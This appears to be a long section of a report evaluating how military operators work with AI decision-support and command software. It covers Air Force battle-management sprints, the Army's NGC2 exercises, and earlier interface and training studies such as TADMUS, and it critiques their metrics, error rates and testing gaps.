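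The figures for July 2025 do not agree. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives the ten-second and 30-fold figures. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude described ten plans in about eight seconds, against three in 16 minutes for human staff. By his figures, the software was 120 times as fast per set of plans, or 400 times as fast per plan, and produced only about three times as many plans. Yet Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. The 30-fold figure may come from one-hour runs in which two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or 300 per problem. The software was clearly much faster than people, but the multiples mean little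 without definitions.

If the software's error rate is "on par" with that of people, 30 times as many options will include 30 times as many wrong ones. For a tool with 70 per cent valid recommendations, 300 options would include about 90 invalid ones. The Air Force reported that one change to the algorithm would have raised that tool's figure above 90 per cent, but the crews did not use the changed version.

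Some of the errors were hard to spot. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. An operator who saw only the weapon, the target and a high ranking would have no reason to reject the plan. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), some tools made such mistakes because the Air Force had not given them weather data. A line reading "weather not considered" would have warned the operator and taken up almost no screen space.

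### Why people's plans did so badly in September

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the September experiment, 97 per cent of the best AI tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of people's plans. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained that the comparison was hard on the people because the organisers gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and only an hour to solve them. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of missile and jammer performance, but people often forgot or misremembered the contents under pressure.

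The company with the best tool had cleaned up all that material for its software to use. People might also have planned better if a screen had shown each missile's range and chance of success beside the target. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gap came from AI and how much from having the right data at hand.

Reporting the best of seven tools also overstates the software's performance. If each tool produced valid plans 90 per cent of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one tool got 29 or more right. Such luck can't explain a gap as wide as 97 to 48 per cent, but a typical tool may have done much worse than the best one. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

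### How many options to show

Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Air Force's model, wants software to offer operators "a rich set of options" to counteract human biases. In Ohlund's example, a bomber could approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and supporting aircraft, so the commander has another plan ready if the situation changes. In the July 2025 sprint, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who would normally have thought of using a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate an object, realised that a satellite might do it without putting an aircraft in danger.

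An operator given 30 times as many options also has 30 times as much to read. Suppose the operator needs 20 seconds to check each option's weapon, range and weather. If software produces ten plans in eight seconds, checking them takes another 3 minutes 20 seconds. The whole job then takes about three and a half minutes instead of 16, which is four to five times as fast rather than 120 times. Checking 300 options would take 100 minutes, longer than the one-hour run in which the crew had 20 problems to solve.

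Operators presumably looked at the top of the ranked list and ignored most of the rest. If so, the ranking matters more than the number of options, because operators would be unlikely to see an excellent plan in 40th place. Neither the Air Force's releases nor the press reports include any measurement of how operators chose, such as how often they took the first option, how far down the list they read or how many invalid plans they accepted. The coastal-defence experiments described by Cha and colleagues offered only two plans at a time, so they cannot show how operators use a long list.

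A short list of options is probably enough for many decisions. If each option has a 70 per cent chance of being valid and their faults are unrelated, the chance that every option is bad falls from 30 per cent with one option to 9 per cent with two and about 3 per cent with three. However, faults in options from the same tool are likely to be related. If the tool ignores cloud, for example, ten plans that use infrared weapons may all fail. Three plans with different weapons or routes would probably be more useful than ten variations on the same plan, and the operator could open the remaining plans if none of the three was suitable.

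Even a short list is useful only if the operator can judge the options on it. Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Software can add most to an operator's thinking by suggesting unfamiliar options, but the operator is also least likely to notice a mistake in those. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favours using AI for narrow tasks in which people still have a good idea of what the answer should look like.

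The combined sprint made the tools' output harder to check. If each of three linked tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73 per cent of the time. An operator who sees just the final plan may not notice that the first tool was wrong about the object. The screen should therefore let the operator check each step.

### Workload, trust and comments on the screens

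Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing recorded operators' performance, workload and teamwork in July 2025, but the official account gives no workload scores. A forerunner of the sprints, held in September 2024, included user experience among its criteria. *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* (U.S. Air Force, 2024) reports that operators commented on the interfaces, but it also gives no scores. After a further sprint in July 2026, the lead researcher, Elizabeth Frost, said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up operators' "cognitive resources". Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, mentions quantitative data supporting the operators' conclusions but does not give it.

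These gaps matter because a tool can speed up decisions and still leave the operator with more work. The Air Force tools presented ranked lists instead of running text, so they may have distracted operators less than the language-model assistant tested by Price and colleagues, but nobody has published data on where the operators looked.

The operators' comments were mostly favourable. Senior Airman Besner Carranza said that choosing a weapon took about ten minutes without the software and much less with it. The tools' rankings often came with reasons, which made battle managers more confident. Captain Steven Mohan said that the developers learned to "speak the language" of the crews, so the tools fitted more naturally into their work. He also saw tools give inaccurate results or fail to recognise a message.

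First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical of the software at the start of the September sprint. She came to trust it more after seeing that some of its plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Using the plans as drafts is sensible if operators have time to find and fix the other 20 per cent. Measuring how much more often operators accepted valid plans than invalid ones would be more useful than measuring their confidence.

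Operators may have a shrinking part in choosing among options. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund distinguishes a person who helps to build a decision from one who makes the final choice after the computer has sorted and ranked everything. The second arrangement saves the operator from working through a long list, but that work is how an operator learns why the other options are worse.

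The most important change to the screens came in May 2026, when the combined sprint gave operators the same interface for every company's software, as Henley (2026) reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. In the April 2025 sprint, developers could choose any format, so a crew might have done well because of either the algorithm or the display. Sharing one interface spares crews from learning several layouts and makes it fairer to compare algorithms. This does not establish whether the shared layout is good, because the crews had no alternative to compare it with.

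### Weaknesses of the trials

The crews did their first runs without the software, so some of the later improvement must have come from practice. In May 2026, Captain Adam Sochia said that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour "a week ago", and that with the tool they could do five or six. In that week the team had also learned the scenario and the kind of answer the organisers wanted. This learning could also explain part of the increase in plans during the second week. A final run without the software would have shown how much the crews had improved through practice.

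Revising the tools during the event lets developers fix a confusing label the same afternoon, but it makes the software hard to evaluate because a result that combines several versions cannot be attributed to any one of them. The operators who suggested the changes also judged the outcome, with the developers sitting beside or behind them, and some may have been too polite to say that a screen was still bad.

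The official accounts do not give the number of operators or the variation in their results. The organisation that ran the sprints also announced the results, without an independent assessor such as DOT&E, though its officers volunteered several of the faults described here. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, one of the organisers, distinguishes the sprints from tests, which people "go in expecting to pass". The sprints are a reasonable way to decide what software to buy, but the Air Force has also used them to claim that AI plans better than people, which requires stronger evidence. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund offered only "initial trends" from the May 2026 data and said analysis was still under way.

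### A fair comparison of interfaces

The software that connected the companies' tools in May 2026 would make it fairly easy to compare screen designs properly. Researchers could keep the algorithm fixed and change only the screen. One version might show a single recommendation, another three contrasting plans and another a ranked list of ten. A further group should plan without AI but with the same cleaned-up data in a searchable table, so that researchers can tell how much of the benefit comes from the algorithm and how much from not having to remember 20 pages.

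Developers would have to stop changing the tools before the trial began. Different operators would use the screens in different orders, so practice did not favour one design. The researchers would plant known faults in some of the plans, such as using an infrared weapon in cloud, and record how many the operators accepted. They would also record the time to a final decision, the options each person opened and NASA-TLX workload. Judges would rate the quality of each plan without knowing which screen or planner had produced it.

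Researchers would need operators to judge about 120 faulty plans on each screen to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 30 to 15 per cent in the share they accept. Twenty-four operators could do this if each judged five per screen, although researchers might want a few more because one person's decisions tend to be similar. They would then need to publish the results for every screen and tool, including those that did badly.

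## Soldiers' use of AI-enabled command software in Army exercises

The US Army has used AI-enabled command software in field exercises with whole divisions. The software is part of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which also includes radios, servers and satellite links. Two divisions have tried different prototypes. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado used one from a team led by the defence company Anduril in the Ivy Sting and Ivy Mass exercises. The 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii used one from a team led by Lockheed Martin in the Lightning Surge exercises. In July 2026 the 4th took its version to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert with 9,000 to 10,000 soldiers.

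Far more people used the software in these exercises than in any experiment described so far, but the Army and its suppliers have published few measurements of how well people work with it. Most of the evidence is what commanders, officials and some soldiers told reporters.

### One map and 45 applications

NGC2 replaces separate systems for jobs such as artillery, supply and airspace management. In *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a U.S. Army press briefing transcript, Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, describes the cell that keeps aircraft out of the path of artillery fire. Each person there has a separate tool, "a box, that talks to another box", and sometimes only one person knows how to operate it. The Army wants to replace the boxes with applications that run on any of its computers and use the same data.

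GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes NGC2 as four layers. The transport layer moves data by radio and satellite, the infrastructure layer stores and processes it, the data layer gives every application a common source of data, and the application layer contains the tools that soldiers use. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), the applications share an interface built around Lattice, Anduril's software. In July, soldiers carried tablets that showed friendly forces, vehicles and buildings in real time.

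A common interface can still be complicated. Ellis said in AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says* (2026) that NGC2 had eight applications at the previous Project Convergence, in early 2025. By August 2026 it had 45, according to AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026). Most operators presumably need only a few of these. But in the nuclear-plant research, busy operators searched less for displays, so an application that takes several steps to open may go unused in a crisis.

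### Teaching software to recognise a tank

*Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) lists AI tools in NGC2 that recognise targets, predict what supplies units will need and help with planning. Target recognition is the best described of these.

At Ivy Sting 2, in November 2025, a drone filmed a firing range and an AI model searched the video. The team had spent the previous week training the model to recognise the old vehicles that soldiers use there for target practice. When the model identified one as a tank, the software generated a fire mission, and a person looked at the target before anyone fired. Ellis said this was faster than working without AI but had no figure for how much faster. He acknowledged that the test involved one target whose location the team roughly knew.

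The test was a reasonable first step, but it shows little about how the model would perform in combat. A model trained for a week on the hulks at one range may do well there but badly against a camouflaged tank in a forest. The test also could not show how many false alarms an operator would face, because there was so little else for the model to find.

Joseph Welch, the official in charge of NGC2, argued that even false targets are only a small burden on soldiers, because the software has already marked where to look and they can reject a mistake quickly instead of searching everywhere. Each false alarm is quick to reject, but many of them can still take a long time. Unmarked targets are the greater danger, because soldiers who check only the places the software marks will miss them. In the tank experiment, even perfect cues drew students' attention away from other things.

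Welch also said that soldiers' responses to the model's recommendations help train it. If a tired soldier approves a wrong identification, that approval could train the model to repeat the error. Automation bias would then affect later recommendations as well as the current one. Developers could guard against this by having other people check a sample of the approved targets, without seeing the model's answer, before using the approvals as training data.

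US forces also use the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence on a map and uses AI to flag possible targets. Public descriptions mostly cover what it can do for a headquarters. There are few detailed accounts from operators, so it is hard to tell how often they reject its suggestions or whether they check them more carefully than NGC2's users do.

### Complaints and fixes

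Developers attended the exercises and changed their software based on what soldiers told them. This table lists the main problems that soldiers and officers reported.

| Exercise | Problem | Response | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy Sting 2, November 2025 | Soldiers wanted artillery software that was easier to use | Developers revised the interface and made some fixes by the next day | Commanders' statements |
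| Ivy Sting 3, December 2025 | The artillery software could not calculate some missions | The missing code was due in January | More than 2,000 fire missions in July 2026, with no breakdown by type |
| Lightning Surge 1, January 2026 | Users received thousands of data objects or none | Developers built a selection tool | One officer's statement |
| Lightning Surge 2, February 2026 | Staff switched between classified and unclassified computers | The division asked for an application to separate the data | None yet |
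| Lightning Surge 2, February 2026 | Changing from one network to another took engineers a lot of work | The division asked for automatic switching | None yet |
| Before Project Convergence | Soldiers in gloves had to type long passwords repeatedly | Developers introduced a single log-in | No published measurements |
| Project Convergence, July 2026 | Some applications lacked data that soldiers needed | No specific fix reported | None yet |
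| Project Convergence, July 2026 | Equipment overheated | Soldiers cooled antennas with wet T-shirts, and officials began looking at other equipment | The T-shirts got some antennas working |

The password change is the most convincing improvement to the interface. Soldiers had been repeatedly typing long, complex passwords in moving vehicles, and typing one only once is easier. The benefit would be easy to measure by timing gloved soldiers as they log in on a rough road and counting their errors.

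Despite fast revision, the Artillery Execution Suite was not ready for every fire mission in a December test. At the November briefing, the artillery battalion's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Dana Lafarier, expected a version due at the end of that month to handle every fire mission the unit needed. In mid-December, a reporter from The Washington Times (2025) watched the division try a demanding live-fire test. The software could not do the calculation for some of the missions, a problem that no screen design would have fixed. Ellis called the test "massively aspirational" and said that the code had not been due until January. The division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives.

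When software fails or takes too long, soldiers turn to manual methods. Ellis pointed out that one unit's first sergeant kept its supply status on ration-pack cardboard. At Project Convergence, some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. These precautions are sensible, but they leave gaps in the shared map, as paper maps did with the older command-post software. A commander may not realise that information is missing.

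### Thousands of data objects

The most detailed account of a complaint and its fix comes from Hawaii. Lightning Surge 1 was the first trial of the 25th's prototype. *LM Accelerates NGC2 Capabilities and Real-Time Decision Making at Lightning Surge 1* (2026), a Lockheed Martin announcement on ASDNews, described the trial as a successful demonstration. A month later, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Brinkman, who runs the division's communications, told reporters about a fault in the same prototype.

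The system brought information from Palantir's software into the common data layer. Brinkman said in Defense One's *25th ID helping the Army smooth out the wrinkles* (2026) that there were thousands of data objects and that nobody could control the flow: "You just either got it all or got nothing." Before Lightning Surge 2, Lockheed Martin and Palantir built an application that let users choose which objects to send to the data layer.

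Brinkman described a fault in how data moved between two pieces of software. The reporter linked this fault to crowded screens, writing that soldiers wanted more control over how much information they saw at once. In the published remarks, Brinkman does not mention anyone overlooking a symbol or struggling to read the display. The link is still plausible, because applications draw on the data layer and more data there can mean more symbols on a map.

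The two problems can occur separately. Suppose 3,000 objects reach the data layer, but an operator's map covers an area containing only 60 of them. Removing 2,000 objects from outside that area would reduce the load on the network but leave all 60 symbols on the map. The operator could hide 40 of those symbols to make the map easier to search, but the network load would stay the same.

Leaving an object out of the data layer is riskier than hiding it on one screen. An operator can bring back a hidden object, and colleagues still have it on their screens. If someone leaves an object out of the data layer, nobody who depends on that layer will receive it, so the person choosing what to send has to guess what every other user will need. If other users could open a list of what was held back, a wrong guess would be easier to correct.

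Brinkman's account is good evidence that users could make a specific complaint and get a new tool within weeks, but it does not show that the tool improved anyone's performance. Researchers could test that by running the same scenario with and without the tool and recording how quickly operators found important objects, how many they missed, and how often an object was missing because somebody had chosen not to send it.

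The selection tool's future is also unclear. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead work on a common data layer and gave Lockheed Martin a smaller role in putting Anduril's product into use. The report does not mention the selection tool, but Palantir is still helping to build the common layer, so the tool or something like it may have survived.

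### Switching screens and following a fire mission

Major General James Bartholomees, the 25th's commander, wanted to eliminate the "swivel chair", or having to turn back and forth between classified and unclassified computers. He said communicating with other forces took "hours and energy" because staff did by hand what software should do. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command also describes soldiers copying information between screens, which is slow and causes errors.

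In August, Ellis said that NGC2's applications were still split between a secret version and one for sensitive but unclassified information. Some separation is necessary for security, because an application that passes data between the two could also leak it. A more realistic goal than ending the split may be for the software to transfer approved items automatically and show their classification on both screens, so that nobody has to retype a grid reference.

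At Ivy Mass in May 2026, every forward observer (a soldier who finds targets for the artillery) had a device connected to the division's system. Sergeant First Class Nicholas Kindel said that the officer who passes missions to the guns could follow each one from beginning to end in real time. This could be much more useful than an automatic receipt, depending on which stages the screen shows and whether a person at the gun confirms any of them. Kindel's account does not cover these points, or what the officer sees if the gun's connection drops. If the last update stays on the screen, a mission that has stopped may look as if it is still in progress.

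Alerts receive even less attention. Neither GAO nor the press accounts of NGC2 count its alerts, although testers counted JBC-P's false Maydays. In one incident, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. This is a sensible defence, but an operator who relies on that application needs to know immediately that it has stopped, why, and what to use instead. Axios does not report what the users saw.

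### What soldiers found in the desert

Ellis thought the shared map was the greatest success of Project Convergence. In Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026), he said that seeing friendly soldiers and suspected enemy positions helped the division fire and move faster. GAO reported in August that the map, NGC2's common operational picture, was still in development.

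DefenseScoop gives a more mixed account, from a reporter who spent four days at the exercise and spoke to dozens of soldiers, suppliers and officials. Soldiers in the fighting units liked the real-time location tracking and some of the AI applications. They also said that some applications did not show all the data they needed and that equipment lost its connection fairly often. Some felt that using the new technology on their missions meant trading one advantage for another. The report does not state how many soldiers held each view.

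Welch, by contrast, said that connectivity remained strong despite constant attempts to disrupt it. The network as a whole may have kept working while individual tablets dropped out. The person holding a tablet, however, depends on that tablet's connection. A vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour travels more than three kilometres in ten minutes, so a tablet disconnected for that long could show the vehicle well away from its true position.

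Ellis also reported that one command-post leader had seen the volume of artillery fire rise by 60 per cent, and that the division took less than four minutes to process each target. The leader did not know why fire had increased. Ellis attributed it largely to better targeting and use of data, but did not say what the increase was measured against. More ammunition, more guns or a different battle plan could also have produced more fire. The figure also does not show how many rounds were aimed at the right targets.

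The other reports of speed measure different things. At Ivy Sting 3, an officer said checking whether it was safe to strike a target had dropped from minutes, sometimes as many as 20, to seconds. The 25th's goal was less than four minutes from detecting an enemy's electronic signals to a shell landing. None of these figures separates the time software saved from the time people spent checking, so they can't show whether operators had longer to think or approved targets faster.

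### Who has checked the claims

The Army Test and Evaluation Command has written detailed reports on several exercises, including users' observations. According to GAO's summary of one report, on an Ivy Sting exercise in January and February 2026, there was progress with the AI applications and the communications links worked well, although the exercise did not test the links fully. Reducing soldiers' mental load was an official goal of Ivy Mass, but Bailey and Walker's account of the exercise for the Army gives no workload scores. Publishing the test command's data on mental load would be more informative than publishing more impressions from generals.

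GAO, which is independent of the Army, approved of how the programme collects and acts on user feedback. Its main criticisms were that the Army, which hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, had neither a detailed schedule for doing so nor an estimate of the lifetime cost. GAO did not assess how easy the screens were to use.

DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025 has no chapter on NGC2, perhaps because the year ended just as the exercises were getting under way. But the report's introduction says that measuring usability and workload is "more critical than ever" as the military adopts complex software and AI.

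Until independent testers publish such measurements, most accounts of NGC2 will come from people with a stake in it. Suppliers want contracts, and commanders who have spent a year on a prototype want it to succeed. Breaking Defense's *Island surge* (2026), a sponsored article, says that soldiers' feedback leads to software changes "in days, not years". The password and data-selection cases make this claim believable, but a supplier has no reason to advertise changes that made the software worse. Soldiers' enthusiasm, even when sincere, may reflect their pleasure at being heard. Ellis said that a sergeant major had postponed retirement to keep working on NGC2, which is strong evidence of commitment but doesn't show that the interface is good.

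Officials were often frank about failures, and Ellis's verdict in August was "functional but not optimized". This frankness makes the complaints fairly credible, because the Army had little to gain by inventing them. The claims of improvement are less well supported, since nobody has published a comparison of the same task before and after a change.

### From two divisions to a corps

The Army has begun to expand the system anyway. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the corps, in Texas, started to receive NGC2's communications and computing equipment in September 2026, but not its data or application layers. Its soldiers are therefore getting a new network before the new screens. I Corps, which is based in Washington state and focuses on the Pacific, is due to receive all four layers, starting with software in October.

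That month the Army also awarded nine companies contracts worth a total of $93.6 million over one year to build more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). More suppliers should give soldiers better tools to choose from, but each company could design alerts and label buttons differently unless the Army enforces common rules.

Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, who commands I Corps, hopes to have NGC2 throughout the corps by the end of fiscal 2027. He told reporters on 13 October that the pace depended on resources outside his control (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Officials and suppliers expect new units to adopt the system faster than the first two divisions did. One of those two, the 4th Infantry Division, had ten months of exercises with developers on hand, but some of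 its soldiers still took whiteboards into the desert.

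## Redesign with users and operator training

Unlike NGC2, a few programmes have published measurements of how operators performed with a new screen or after new training. Most of their systems contained little or no AI, so the results are better evidence of how people read a screen and learn to question a machine than of how good a machine's advice is.

### Observe, prototype, test, revise, retest

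Designers who work closely with users usually go through five steps and then repeat them. Each catches different problems.

| Step | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Observe operators using the current system | Workarounds, and facts that operators have to carry in their heads | Problems that a new tool will create |
| Build a prototype | Wrong ideas about what operators need, while changes are still cheap | Slow networks, bad data and crashes |
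| Test it with users on realistic tasks | Misread symbols, missed alerts and features nobody uses | Rare faults and the effects of months of use |
| Revise the design | Conflicts between the changes that users want | New faults that the revision introduces |
| Retest on the same kind of task | Whether the revision helped | Harm to tasks outside the test |

A small test is enough to find common faults. If a label misleads 30 per cent of operators, there is an 83 per cent chance that it will mislead at least one of five people in a test. If it misleads only 5 per cent, the chance falls to 23 per cent, and designers would need to test 45 people to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing the problem at least once.

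Testing a redesigned interface is easy to put off. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* describes a screen for people who supervise unmanned vehicles. An evaluation showed that operators had to open each task to find important details, so the designers moved those details to the top level without removing any functions. They left the evaluation of the new version to future research. The change is sensible, but the extra details could crowd the top level. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2010), in *Decisions, Decisions ... and Even More Decisions*, complain more broadly that people often claim, without appropriate testing, that digital systems for land warfare make decisions faster and better.

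### What the standards ask for

The Pentagon has long rated the maturity of technology using nine technology readiness levels. In August 2025 it adopted a matching scale of human readiness levels, which tracks whether a system is ready for people to use safely and effectively. The first three levels cover research on users and the requirements that follow from it. The middle three cover testing prototypes in increasingly realistic simulations, and the last three cover representative operators testing and using the finished system.

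The Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) advises programmes to raise both ratings in step, so that someone checks that people can use the software before it reaches units. Pamela Savage-Knepshield, who leads this work for the Army's artillery software, wants simple systems so that soldiers can "focus on their job and not memorizing what the buttons mean". However, the announcement does not require programmes to apply the scale. Ratings for AI systems may also become outdated, because if developers retrain a classifier or move its alerts to another part of the screen, earlier tests with users may no longer describe the system that crews have.

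MIL-STD-1472, the US military's human engineering standard, gives rules for the equipment itself. Its main rules on these subjects are:

- **Alerts:** Operators must be able to tell a warning from a less urgent caution. Flashing red is for emergencies, steady red for failures, yellow for marginal conditions and green for normal ones. Sounds must be audible above the noise of the workplace.
- **Feedback:** The system must show the operator that it has accepted an input, and that it is still working if the response takes time.
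- **Layout:** Designers should group displays and controls that operators use together, put the most important ones where they are easiest to see and reach, and keep the arrangement consistent.

A screen can follow all these rules and still work badly. The word "delivered" beside an order gives feedback but doesn't show that anyone has read the order. Red marks hostile units on military maps as well as faults, so a red mark may mean an enemy or a broken radio. A system can give every alert the right colour and still produce fifty false alarms an hour. Following standards prevents known mistakes, but only a test with operators can show how the parts work together.

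### A display for the captain of a warship

The most thorough of these programmes was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which the US Navy started after the Vincennes shootdown. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes how the researchers first watched experienced officers work through simulated air defence with their existing displays. Despite their experience, the officers made the mistakes that had contributed to the shootdown. They mixed up track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, attributed one aircraft's actions to another, and kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later.

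In an analysis of how officers assessed situations, 87 per cent of their information exchanges involved matching events to something familiar, and only 12 per cent involved working out a new explanation. The designers therefore concentrated on displays that an officer could take in at a glance. They also decided that the software should present data already in the ship's computers in a more useful form, without filtering it or making decisions.

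One window plotted a track's altitude and range over time, along with the ranges of its weapons and the ship's. Another showed the planned responses to that type of track, when each was due and which the crew had already carried out. A third listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions behind it, for example, that an aircraft was armed. The third window would suit an AI classifier well because it shows an officer what must be true for the label to be right.

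Before the crew tests, Rummel asked experienced officers to choose between versions of the windows (*Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, 1995). One version of the alert window listed every alert in chronological order, so a single aircraft could fill several lines. The other showed only the latest alert for each track, with a button to open the earlier ones. Of the 11 officers whose complete choices Rummel reports, eight preferred the shorter list. In this version, however, if an officer cancelled a track's latest alert, the track's earlier alerts became unavailable until a new one arrived.

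### Eight crews with and without the display

Morrison and colleagues then tested a prototype with eight expert teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons and sensors. Every team completed two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. The scenarios were crowded peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft.

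Teams using the prototype identified significantly more of the critical tracks at the early and middle checks, judged against the choices of five independent experts. There was no difference by the late check, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams using the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, but they did not issue more warnings or point their fire-control radars at more aircraft. This is encouraging, because a display that only made officers more nervous would probably have increased all three.

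The teams also talked less, with fewer requests for sensor data and less need for clarification about speed, altitude and identity. The prototype did not help officers find a track on the map, and questions about that did not decrease. Officers asked less about the information the display showed, which is good evidence that the display itself caused the change.

The published test of how often teams exchanged data (p < .05) appears to count 16 pairs of runs as independent, although only eight teams took part, so the result is less certain than it looks. Morrison and colleagues conclude that the display contributed to lower workload. Less talking may mean less work, but workload is not among the four subjects they list for measurement, which were usefulness, situation awareness, communication and ease of use.

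The test also changed the design. Officers found the windows that relied on text harder to use, particularly the alerts list. In the revised version, each high-priority track had its own button along the bottom of the screen, containing a small alert light. The light turned cyan only if a new alert had arrived since the officer last looked at that track. Holding down the button opened the track's alerts, which showed their age instead of the clock time because officers had wanted that information. The designers also put the map and the other windows on one display and used an arrow to show whether each aircraft was climbing or descending.

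However, the improved results came from the earlier version. Morrison and colleagues were still testing the revision when they published, so their figures do not show that the new alert light was better than the list.

### Adding training to the display

The final TADMUS experiment combined a new display with training. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) compared eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. The 96 naval officers had served for nearly ten years on average. In the trained teams, only the commanding officer and the tactical action officer used the display, after a 45-minute tutorial.

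The training took about five and a half hours, according to the experiment's plan, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* by Johnston, Paris and Smith. Officers spent two and a half hours on a computer course in decision-making and half an hour learning to recognise good and bad teamwork. They then practised two scenarios and reviewed them with an instructor. The display could replay a scenario and pause it at a difficult moment, such as when a suspicious aircraft was close enough to fire but still in its own country's airspace.

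A rater who did not know which teams had trained scored them significantly higher on exchanging information, communicating and leadership. The researchers also calculated an efficiency score for each officer:

E = (P − W) / √2

P is the team's performance and W is the workload the officer reported, both in standard deviations from the average. A positive score means performance was high relative to workload.

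| Average efficiency | Training and display | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding officer and tactical action officer | 0.199 | −0.315 |
| The other four officers | −0.049 | 0.081 |

All six members of a team share the same P, so the difference between the two rows must come from workload. Multiplying the differences by √2 shows that workload fell by about 0.9 standard deviations more for the two officers with the display than for their four colleagues, relative to the teams that had neither. However, a display that reduces a commander's workload may not reduce the crew's. If the trained teams performed at least as well as the others, the four officers without the display must have reported a workload at least 0.18 standard deviations higher than their counterparts did.

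The clearest gains were in actions that were correct but late. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the trained teams were more deliberate. Taking longer can help a team avoid shooting down an airliner, but it can also leave too little time to respond to an incoming missile.

The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from training. The researchers could not randomly assign officers to the two conditions, and the trained teams took part for two days instead of one. Five other teams had used the display without the training in 1998, to refine the procedure, but the 2002 comparison excludes them. A better experiment would have had four groups: display only, training only, both and neither.

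### Sound and touch for crews of robotic vehicles

The US Army Research Laboratory used a similar cycle for soldiers who will control robotic combat vehicles from inside a crewed one. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright (2020) set a goal of improving crews' understanding of the robots' actions, intentions, goals and reasoning by at least 25 per cent by the end of fiscal 2019.

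The team revised the Warfighter Machine Interface, the Army's own software for driving the vehicles, aiming their weapons and sharing a map. Their laboratory had 14 crew stations, each with three touchscreens, running the real software with simulated vehicles. They planned four changes:

1. A route planner that showed its reasoning, and a display for comparing routes
2. Sound and touch cues to help crews keep track of their surroundings
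3. Vibrations driven by the vehicle's laser sensor, so that crews did not have to rely on vision alone
4. Guides for keeping several vehicles in formation

Each change went through brainstorming, joint coding by scientists and engineers, internal tests and an experiment comparing it with the original interface. The cues were meant to help a soldier who sees a threat on a map work out where it is relative to a vehicle that may be facing any direction. Spoken directions take up radio time.

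Experiments had given good reason to expect cues to help. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013), 60 people searched for targets across several screens. With sound and touch cues together, they found targets more than 43 per cent faster than with no cues and missed 86 per cent fewer. The earlier experiments on platoon leaders and tank crews also suggested that cues help.

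Perelman and colleagues report that the team built and tested the changes, but their overview describes only aims and methods. The 25 per cent improvement is therefore a goal, and scores would be needed to show that it was achieved. The goal is also impossible for crews that start with high scores. A crew that answered 40 per cent of questions correctly would need to reach 50 per cent, but one that started at 85 per cent would need to exceed 100 per cent. And understanding a robot is only useful if it leads to better decisions, such as taking control before the robot drives into a ditch.

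### Fading the less important radar symbols

*Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, a master's thesis by Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025) at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes a recent example of the cycle. They worked with the defence company Saab on screens that would adapt to a radar operator's workload. They interviewed users, drew up several designs, had people with operational experience try them, then revised one and tested it again. They had no working AI, so they chose by hand what it would prioritise and told participants to assume those choices were right.

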